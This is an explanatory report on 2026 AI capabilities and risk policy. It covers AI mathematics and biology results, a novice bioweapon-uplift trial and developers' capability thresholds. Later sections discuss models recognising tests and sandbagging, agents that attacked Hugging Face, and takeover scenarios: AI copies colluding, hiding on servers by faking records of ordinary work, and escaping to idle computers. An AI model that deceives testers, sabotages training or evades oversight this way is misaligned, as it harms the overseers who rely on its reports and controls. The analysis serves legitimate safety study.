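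Slowing AI development is harder than pausing work on one model. When OpenAI put tighter security restrictions on GPT-6 Astra in August, the computing power it used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Its researchers made up about 85% of the drop by shifting work to other models. The restrictions may still have made the company safer, but they did little to reduce total training.

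## How good are AI systems at science, and could they help make weapons?

AI systems are now finding proofs that mathematicians had tried and failed to find, and they have made smaller contributions to biology. The evidence that they could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon is much less clear. In a large trial, AI models from mid-2025 gave novices little or no measurable help in a real laboratory, but today's models are far more capable.

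### Mathematics

FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark from Epoch AI, consists of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and that Epoch AI now considers the test too easy to be useful.

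Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested AI on problems that, unlike those above, nobody had solved. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied hundreds of problems that remain open, and Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about them, chose 68 that seemed especially hard and interesting. Each AI system had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two.

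Mathematicians hadn't solved any of the 68 problems, so a score of 3% doesn't mean that Astra is worse than they are. It does suggest that the model can't reliably solve hard open problems on a modest budget. Other attempts have solved more. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in a single release from OpenAI.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

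That release, on 6 October 2026, contained 722 manuscripts written largely by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. One manuscript claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open question about how well computers can approximate solutions to certain problems.

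Experts haven't confirmed most of these claims, but computers have checked many of the proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The rest are less certain. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician, expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable but thinks some will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

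Even when a proof passes Lean's check, a mathematician must confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Lean also doesn't check whether an idea is new. OpenAI had published ten other results in August, all with Lean proofs, and experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager had claimed that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, but it had only found existing solutions that Bloom had missed. The company's researchers withdrew the claim, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

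The manuscripts are also hard to read. One mathematician said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown the paper on one of his favourite problems straight in the bin (Information Age, *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock*, 2026). Being hard to read makes the manuscripts less useful to people, who often learn more from the method than from the answer. It matters less to an AI system that could use the results without a readable explanation.

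The most famous claim about the model came a month before the release, when OpenAI said it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem asks whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions, and it carries a $1 million prize. The work took 88 hours, plus 17 more to write and check the proof in Lean. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, called the problem "apparently" solved but has not finished its review. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem allege that OpenAI accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies.

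Even if every unchecked proof were wrong, well over a hundred results would remain, far more than any mathematician produces in a year. That is strong evidence that the model is better than the best experts at some kinds of proof. But the 372 groups of results came from about 4,000 problems, so the model probably failed at most of them. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures too, which would show the model's limits.

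It is less clear whether the model can choose good questions. AI agents lacked this kind of judgement when Kirgis and colleagues asked them to do open-ended AI research. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that they suspect the model posed some of the questions itself, because these were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this.

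### Biology

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 AI agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 for closer study. This work would take an expert weeks or months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. One agent found a string of short, repeated pieces of DNA beside two genes, one for a known enzyme and one for a protein of unknown function. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

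Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". A scientist at the University of Copenhagen disputes how much credit Claude deserves. He says his team had been sharing their research with Claude and that the finding matched their work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The New York Times, which first published the story, reported that the team had studied the system for four years.

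Outsiders can't easily tell whether the agents discovered the system independently or recognised it because information from the Copenhagen team's conversations had somehow reached them. Two groups may have found it separately, and Dario Amodei said a Stanford team had also described a similar but distinct system. The enzyme itself was already known from earlier studies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, and nobody yet knows what the whole system does. Feng Zhang, one of the pioneers of CRISPR, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in comments that Anthropic released.

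Anthropic's work on protein design has been better tested. Two of its models designed "binders", proteins that attach to a chosen target, which can be a first step towards a drug. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that two outside laboratories tested the designs and found at least one that worked for each of 14 of the 15 targets. When the models designed binders for all the targets in one session, 23% to 27% of the designs worked, compared with 10% to 15% in a typical project, according to pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task*.

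These numbers come from Anthropic, and researchers had already studied most of the targets extensively. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* also reports success rates from 90% for one target to zero for another. Still, this is good evidence that AI can do useful design work in biology with little human help.

### Why mathematics is ahead

A mathematician with a Lean proof can find out within hours, often minutes, whether it is valid. But a biologist with a promising protein design has to order the DNA, have somebody make the protein, and test it. If the test fails, the cause might be a bad design, a contaminated sample or human error.

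As with hacking, developers can train a model on the results of quick, certain checks, and the model can use them to discard ideas that fail. A model can generate protein designs just as quickly, but about three-quarters of Claude's didn't work, and Anthropic needed a laboratory to find out which ones.

Similarly, in the enzyme discovery, searching the database took less than a day, but working out what the system does requires experiments. Human scientists carry out all of Anthropic's experiments. AI can shorten that work by suggesting which ones to do first, but it can't make cells grow faster.

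A person who wants to make a weapon faces this difficulty too, and with fewer people able to help.

### Could AI help a novice make a known weapon?

People worry that AI might give someone with little training help that used to require an expert. They worry mostly about existing weapons, or diseases that scientists already know how to work with.

Test scores seem to support this worry. The Virology Capabilities Test has questions about solving practical problems in virology experiments. Götting and colleagues, who introduced the test in *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. But the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives results for a newer AI model, notes that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures relevant knowledge,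 not the ability to complete a biological attack.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such knowledge helps novices in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Half could use the internet but not AI. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, with the usual safety filters switched off.

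Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model work with viruses. They worked alone, without instructions or a teacher. The main measure was whether they completed a core sequence of three tasks.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
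| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

AI didn't measurably help people complete the sequence, and both groups did far worse than expected. But so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

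Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might somewhat reduce a novice's chances of success, or it might more than double them. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

Other results suggested a small benefit. The AI group got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. AI seems to have helped people more with getting started than with finishing.

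Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why the models did so much better on written tests than at helping novices. Experts write the test questions using the right technical terms, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. The models often made mistakes on one of the more technical tasks. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

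#### What has changed since the trial

The trial ended in August 2025. Participants began with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only towards the end. The leading models now handle much longer tasks and make fewer errors, so the same trial with today's models could produce different results. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst harm that the most capable models could do.

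How much a newer model would change the result depends on what held the participants back. It would probably make fewer technical mistakes, and might be better at detecting when a novice has asked the wrong question. It couldn't do the physical lab work for them, but hands-on skill may be less of a barrier than people assume, at least for some steps. More than half of the participants without AI succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a mentor.

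In 2026, Anthropic judged that its newer models reach CB-1, its threshold for significant help with known chemical and biological weapons. This doesn't contradict the trial, since these models are much newer. But Anthropic was judging whether its own models could help, which is different from measuring how many more people would succeed.

Most people also can't use these models without safeguards. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, passes some questions about biology and chemistry to an earlier model. According to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, researchers soon complained because they ask many of the same questions for legitimate reasons. Such safeguards offer little protection if someone can get similar help from an open-weight model.

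### Could AI help an expert make a new one?

The results for novices are weak evidence of how much AI helps trained scientists, who can spot bad suggestions, ask better questions and do the laboratory work. Hong and colleagues think this may be why other studies have found that AI speeds up trained researchers' work, even though it barely helped the novices in their own study.

The potential harm is also greater, because governments have tests, treatments or vaccines for some known threats but might have nothing ready for a new one. However, far fewer people have the training and resources to attempt this, and most of those who do have no wish to kill on a large scale.

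In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 hadn't reached CB-2, the company's threshold for novel weapons. The system card also says that without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Both statements can be true, because a model might save a skilled team a lot of time on work it already understands without helping it create something new. But the difference is hard to measure, and outsiders mostly have to rely on Anthropic's judgement.

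The protein results are some reason for concern because they show that AI can design new biological molecules that work. They are still a long way from a weapon. The models had a single, well-defined aim, and laboratory tests could show whether they had achieved it. It is much harder to predict what something new would do in the human body or whether it would spread through a population, and no simple laboratory test can determine either. Anthropic appears to have taken the risk seriously, since The Next Web reports that it kept the protein work off its most capable model.

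### Obstacles outside the model

Making a weapon takes more than good advice. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and some trained scientists, tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s and failed. It turned to nerve gas and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995, far fewer than it had hoped.

A group like this might have more time and motivation than students paid by the hour, but it would also face several difficulties that the trial avoided. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, didn't have to hide what they were doing, and completed the tasks separately, without having to combine them into one project. Even under these conditions, only 9 of the 153 completed the core sequence.

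Many companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer has a legitimate reason to want it, and compare the order with the DNA of known dangerous organisms. A language model can't make a company fill an order it has refused, but the customer can try a less careful supplier. A check based on known organisms is also less likely to catch something new, so screening is a better defence against novices copying a known disease than against experts designing their own.

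Testing is probably the hardest obstacle for AI to remove. A group working in secret can't try its weapon on people without revealing itself, and may not learn that the weapon doesn't work until it attacks. Mathematicians using AI can discard a thousand bad proofs in an afternoon, but a weapon maker can't check designs that quickly. A state can test far more than a small group can and already employs people with the necessary skills, so it needs less basic help from AI and might gain more from AI that designs something new.

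These are the kind of external limits that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise, and they are more effective here than online. They would also limit an AI system trying to obtain a weapon for its own purposes, since it would need people to do the laboratory work.

AI systems may not always need people to carry out physical experiments. Amodei hasn't ruled out letting Claude operate laboratory equipment, with appropriate safeguards. Laboratories that run experiments automatically for remote customers could greatly speed up medical research, but they would also let a novice, or an AI system, get skilled work done without learning to do it. Their operators would have to check what each experiment was for, much as DNA suppliers check their orders.

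## How do developers and regulators treat the four abilities?

No major AI developer or regulator uses exactly the same list of four abilities as writers on AI catastrophe. Nearly all worry about weapons research, and most worry about hacking. They disagree about persuasion, and none has set a level of strategic planning that would by itself require action.

Developers build their safety policies around capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months. The current policies are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026). A month after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development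 in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise its policy, but in November it was still using the same two levels, "High" and "Critical", according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI dates from July 2025. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign may face closer scrutiny. The International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out in February 2026, reviews the evidence for governments and sets no rules. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the work, with more than 100 other experts.

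| | Persuasion | Strategic planning | Hacking | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not tracked since April 2025 | No threshold; studies "long-range autonomy" | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws. Critical: does this against many well-defended systems, or invents new attacks | Weapons: helps a novice make a known one (High) or an expert make a new one (Critical). AI research: acts like a skilled assistant for every researcher (High) or fully automates the work (Critical) |
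| Google DeepMind | Can substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | No threshold; tracks stealth and situational awareness | Gives enough help with major attacks to add severe harm | Weapons: gives enough help to add severe harm. AI research: greatly speeds it up or automates it |
| Anthropic | No threshold | No threshold; covers AI systems placed where they could commit sabotage | No threshold | Weapons: helps people with basic training make a known one, or replaces rare experts in making a new one. AI research: replaces all its researchers or doubles the pace of progress |
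| EU code | Harmful manipulation | Considered as a source of risk | Cyber offence | Weapons; AI research under loss of control |
| International AI Safety Report | Influence and manipulation | Discussed under loss of control | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons; AI research under loss of control |

Google DeepMind's wording in the last two columns comes from its September 2025 version, and version 3.1 still has levels for all three areas. The EU code requires each company to set its own levels and to describe how each risk might arise in practice, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

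### Similar worries, different thresholds

The developers agree most about known weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic both ask whether a model would help someone with a basic technical background, so a model could reach the threshold while knowing less than an expert. For new weapons, which Anthropic takes to mean ones that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19, it asks whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of perhaps a few hundred specialists worldwide.

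OpenAI and Anthropic both compare a model with the help people could get in a fixed past year. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses the best AI models of 2023. The baseline doesn't move, so a developer can't excuse each new model by saying the last one was nearly as helpful.

Developers and regulators agree less about hacking. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised OpenAI's High level as vague and noted that AI might make human hackers far more capable before it automated their work. It also described the Critical level as seeming extremely high. Less than 17 months after publishing the current wording, OpenAI decided that a model had reached the Critical level.

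Anthropic's policy has no hacking threshold, but a separate document it wrote to comply with California's AI law covers cyber offence. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that this document contains nothing binding about models Anthropic uses internally. If Calvin is right, the gap matters because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI had never released.

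For AI research, the companies' thresholds are set at very different speeds of progress. OpenAI's Critical level requires either a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI doesn't define whom the agent must outperform. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally tripled in a year, the combined gain would be ninefold, and a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain.

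Anthropic has rewritten this threshold twice since February 2026 and says that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". In April, it clarified that the threshold meant a doubling of progress rather than of researchers' productivity. In July, it added that a steady or slowing pace of progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

In November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model did not meet it, though it was uncertain about this. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Acting on a forecast leaves more time to prepare but makes the decision harder for outsiders to check.

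### What happens when a model reaches a threshold

In its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. The company now commits to delaying its most capable models only if it has a significant lead or strong evidence that every competitor at that level has good safety measures. It says it may also pause in other cases.

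Anthropic's reason is that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. This is a real problem, but it also makes the promise weakest when companies are racing closely and are most tempted to cut corners.

In November, Anthropic voluntarily postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei also proposed a law that would limit recursive self-improvement and let regulators block the training or release of a model if the risks were unacceptable.

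OpenAI's policy is stricter on paper. It requires safeguards before release at the High level and during development at the Critical level. At the Critical level, the company must also halt further development until it has specified the safeguards needed. But OpenAI's leaders, overseen by a board committee, decide whether a model has reached either level and whether its safeguards are good enough. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* similarly criticises Google DeepMind for still relying on its own judgement with limited outside accountability.

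### The dispute over persuasion

OpenAI's first policy, in 2023, included persuasion as a risk category. A model would have reached the Critical level if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

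OpenAI gave two main reasons. It said the risks of persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also thought many of these risks needed a society-wide response. OpenAI said it would continue to forbid political manipulation and investigate misuse of its products.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework tracks an ability only if it has a plausible path to severe harm, can be measured, and could lead to an outcome that people couldn't already achieve with older tools. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion doesn't fit these criteria well, since people can correct a false belief and it's hard to say how many deaths a shift in opinion would cause.

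Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added a level for "harmful manipulation". This level covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, as quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google DeepMind (2025) presented the addition as part of a broader effort to keep up with emerging risks.

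Google DeepMind (2026) calls the level for manipulation exploratory. To develop it, researchers randomly assign people to groups, including one without AI and one with a model told to steer them. They measure people's attitudes before and after, and also look at what people do. The tests measure how well a model manipulates people and how readily it tries.

The two companies therefore disagree less than their lists suggest. Google DeepMind has committed to studying a possible danger, and OpenAI has said that persuasion doesn't yet belong with weapons and hacking. But OpenAI also leaves persuasion off its list of "research categories", which is for abilities that fail its criteria but still deserve study, and this is harder to defend. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi accepts that some of the response has to come from society but says this doesn't excuse OpenAI.

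Since OpenAI made its decision, Hackenburg and colleagues have shown that researchers can measure persuasion on a large scale and that AI can outperform skilled human persuaders in text. These findings weaken any argument that the ability can't be measured or isn't new, but they don't show that persuasion would cause severe harm.

The dispute also has less practical effect in Europe. Companies that sign the EU code must always assess four risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University: weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. OpenAI has signed, so it must assess manipulation whether or not its own policy tracks it. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to explain how its practices fit the code and California's law.

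The International AI Safety Report takes a middle position. It found that in experiments, AI-written content could be about as effective as human-written content at changing beliefs, and that people were already using AI for manipulation, though not yet widely. The report came out four months before the contest in which AI outperformed champion debaters.

Google DeepMind treats manipulation as a form of misuse, so its capability level for manipulation concerns people who use a model to manipulate others. A model that talked its own supervisors into giving it more access would be a different problem. OpenAI comes closest to covering that problem with two research categories, "undermining safeguards", which includes deception, and "long-range autonomy", which includes tricking people when an attack requires it.

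### Why nobody has a threshold for strategy

Strategic planning is useful for almost everything, so a limit on it would apply to a model that schedules hospital staff as well as one that plans a coup. It is also the hardest of the four abilities to measure.

Developers look for planning combined with more specific abilities. OpenAI's long-range autonomy category covers a model that could cause severe harm by carrying out a long series of actions without human direction. Google DeepMind tracks stealth and situational awareness, which would help a model plan ways around human oversight. Under the EU code, companies should consider long-term planning, forecasting and strategising when they look for sources of risk.

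Anthropic's closest threshold depends on where a system works as well as what it can do. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have both access to sensitive assets and a "moderate" capacity for independent action and subterfuge. The system must plausibly be able to commit sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this is most likely to happen first inside AI companies, where a system could interfere with the training of its successors. This fits the argument that power depends on access, since a model could reach the threshold because its owner gave it a new job.

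All of these concern AI systems that act on their own, so none would clearly apply to a model that only advised a general or a would-be dictator, however good its advice. Carlsmith's list and that of Shevlane and colleagues both include political strategy, so this is probably the largest gap between the theory and the policies.

### What a place on the list is evidence of

An institution puts an ability on one of these lists when it thinks the ability could plausibly cause great harm and is worth measuring. Readers can infer little from this about how likely the harm is. OpenAI, for example, requires a plausible way for the ability to lead to severe harm, but not an estimate of how often anyone would use it that way.

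The lists are also less independent than they look. OpenAI says that Meta's policy influenced its own criteria and that it adopted reports similar to Anthropic's. GovAI describes such policies as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. Bengio co-wrote the 2023 proposal by Shevlane and colleagues, and he helped lead the drafting of both the EU code and the International AI Safety Report. The agreement among the five lists is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if five groups had reached the same view separately.

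An ability's absence from a developer's or regulator's list of risks is weak evidence that it is safe. The institution might leave out a danger because it can't measure it, or because another document covers it. The wording of a threshold and the action it requires are better guides to how seriously a company takes a risk than whether the risk is listed.

### When models recognise a test

Thresholds depend on tests, and models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. The International AI Safety Report found that this had become more common since its first edition, and warned that developers could miss dangerous abilities as a result. A model that recognises a test might hide what it can do, which researchers call "sandbagging", or behave better than it would in normal use.

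Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it believes are real, but never when it suspects a test. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, its testers will see it misbehave in only 1% of tests. Running more tests of the same kind would measure that 1% more precisely, but would not bring the estimate any closer to 10%.

Recognising a test doesn't always improve behaviour, however. The agents that broke into Hugging Face knew they were in one.

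Developers have several ways to allow for models recognising tests or deliberately underperforming on them (sandbagging). OpenAI says it will either use methods designed to overcome sandbagging or assume that a model's capability matches the highest reasonable estimate. Researchers can also look for signs of test recognition in a model's internal activity, suppress them, and see whether its behaviour gets worse. Anthropic has tried this. It also plans to keep records of all critical AI development work, so that it can search them for bad behaviour outside tests, and wants outside reviewers who understand how tests can mislead.

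Assuming the worst works best when most models are clearly below a threshold. As models get closer to it, tests rule out less and developers have to rely more on judgement. Anthropic (2026) said in February that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that its models had reached its earlier threshold for AI research, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It decided to write reports on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models even if those models seemed to fall short of the threshold.

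Anthropic also expects AI systems to do much of the analysis behind future risk assessments, and warns that those systems might manipulate the evidence. METR already relied on one of the attacking models when it investigated the Hugging Face attack.

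## Can weaker AI systems already cause these harms?

Even an AI system no better than an ordinary professional might do great harm if its developer ran hundreds of millions of copies, or if it could keep trying until something worked. A powerful person could use such a system to replace people who would refuse to help with a crime. People might also slowly hand over so many decisions to AI that they lost control without anyone seizing power. Capability thresholds could miss these risks because they assume that a model becomes dangerous once it is skilled enough.

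AI systems of late 2026 can already cause serious harm in some of these ways, as the break-ins at real companies show. The catastrophic versions mostly require more capable systems, such as AI that can do almost any office job or robots that can replace soldiers, and neither exists yet.

### Enough copies to rival a population

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the numbers argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He imagined an AI system that could do any remote job about as well as a person, and asked how many copies its developer could run.

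The answer is large because training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky adapted his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and assumed that such a system would arrive around 2036:

1. Training the system takes 10^30 operations (basic arithmetic steps).
2. Running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second.
3. The computing power that trained the system could therefore run one copy for 10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds.
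4. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so this comes to roughly 300 million years, or 300 million copies running for a year.

That many copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population, and more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces. The copies could also earn money to rent more computers, and look for ways to run more copies on each computer. Karnofsky thought their number could quickly reach billions. He argued that if a population of that size had human-like skills and wanted to disempower humanity, people would be in serious trouble even if no single copy was unusually clever.

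Only the ratio of the first two numbers matters. Karnofsky's figure for the running cost is about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and changing only that figure to hers would cut the total to about 30 million. He notes that using all her central assumptions would raise the total.

A reader of *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on the forum LessWrong suggested a different check. As a rule of thumb, the computing power used to train a language model can generate about as much text as the model learned from. If a model learned from 30 trillion tokens and a person thinks through about 240,000 tokens in a working day, the same computing power would supply about 125 million working days of thought, or half a million working years. This is about one six-hundredth of Karnofsky's figure, though a large company has many more chips than it uses to train one model.

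The first expert-level systems might also be expensive to run, because many models now do better on hard problems when they use more computing power to reason through them. In *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research imagined a company with $15 million worth of computing power an hour, equal to the cost of 50,000 human experts at $300 an hour each. If the AI cost ten times as much per hour as a human expert but worked four times as many hours, the company would have the equivalent of only 20,000 experts. Greenblatt expected costs to fall so quickly that this stage might last three months or less.

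#### How many are running now?

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates how much human work GPT-5 could do on OpenAI's hardware. GPT-5 was producing around 19 trillion tokens a day. Dividing this by 240,000 tokens a day per person gives about 80 million workers. But GPT-5 used far more than 240,000 tokens to do a day's worth of METR's software tasks, which suggests between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods and got 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

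Karnofsky's figure measures how much work GPT-5 could do on tasks within its ability, not the number of independent agents. Companies have reported far fewer agents. Anthropic's main internal platform had about 30,000 at work at any one time in August, one ten-thousandth of that figure, though this excludes the agents its customers run.

Weaker AI systems seem to be limited more by ability than by how many copies can run. Karnofsky's argument depends on AI that can do any remote worker's job, but Epoch AI tried six models on its own work and none met its standard for an employee. Copies of a model also share the same weaknesses. If one copy can't tell which plan is worth carrying out, a million copies can try more plans but may all choose badly.

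Some forecasts of huge AI workforces concern much stronger systems, so they are little evidence of what large numbers of weaker systems could do. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human speed. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of millions of copies, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner.

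#### Bodies, rivals and warnings

Karnofsky responds to the objection that software has no body much as Carlsmith did, by arguing that AI systems could recruit people to help them and operate robots remotely. He compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet, and he thinks we would worry about those people even if they could never reach Earth.

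The AI systems would still need somewhere safe from anyone who wanted to switch them off, which Karnofsky calls a "headquarters". Human allies might rent a property for them, or the systems might hide on their own company's servers by faking records of ordinary work.

One LessWrong reader pointed out that AI systems also depend on people to run power stations and replace broken parts. Systems that killed everyone would soon fail too, unless they had many thousands of capable robots. Another reader answered that the systems could survive for decades on salvaged chips and scrap metal. But today's robots couldn't do the salvaging, so a system that planned ahead would have good reason to keep people alive. It might still enslave them, which Karnofsky also counts as defeat.

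A second objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so no one system could overpower the rest. Epoch AI reports in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that much of the world's AI computing power lies outside the top laboratories, which supports this objection. Karnofsky accepts that a balance of power is a reasonable answer to many frightening stories about AI, but he thinks this answer fails if AI systems with different owners side with one another against people.

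The AI systems would first have to trust one another. Another LessWrong reader asked how they could arrange this without their overseers finding out. If the systems exchanged emails, people could read the messages, or pose as an AI and ask about the plan.

The Hugging Face attack offers some evidence for both sides. The agents coordinated through messages that people could have read but didn't act on in time. But the agents all belonged to one company, so the attack is much weaker evidence about whether rival companies' systems would cooperate.

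Finally, people might see a rebellion coming and stop it. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but notes that civil wars and revolutions can start quickly once people see a chance of winning. To rebel this way, AI systems would have to wait for a good moment. The Hugging Face agents instead exposed themselves over a test they could already have passed. Systems with such poor judgement can do serious damage but would be unlikely to keep a worldwide conspiracy secret.

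Karnofsky argues that keeping the number of AI systems low would not remove the danger either. He borrows the researcher Carl Shulman's description of such a world as full of dry tinder waiting for a spark, because an AI that escaped could copy itself onto computers that nobody was using for AI.

### One success in 300 attempts

An attacker who usually fails can make up for it by trying many times. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that 300 attempts all fail is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the chance of at least one success is about 95%. With a 0.1% chance per attempt, the attacker would need about 3,000 attempts to have the same chance.

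This argument applies even to systems with very little ability, as long as they have some chance of success and attempts are cheap. Current systems meet both conditions for some kinds of hacking and fraud. UK AISI estimated that a long attack with an open-weight model would cost $46, so 300 attempts would cost about $14,000. A criminal gang could afford that and might recover it from a single ransom.

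But the 95% figure assumes that failed attempts never alert the defenders. The table shows how much even a small risk of being stopped matters when each attempt has a 1% chance of success.

| Chance that defenders stop the attacker after each failure | Chance of a success within 300 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 88% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 2% | 34% |
| 10% | 9% |

An attacker who relies on repeated attempts has to go undetected through many failures, so even a small chance of detection on each attempt is enough to make the plan fail. Repetition therefore helps someone who can test attacks in private much more than it helps an AI system trying to escape a developer that is watching it.

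#### When attempts fail or succeed together

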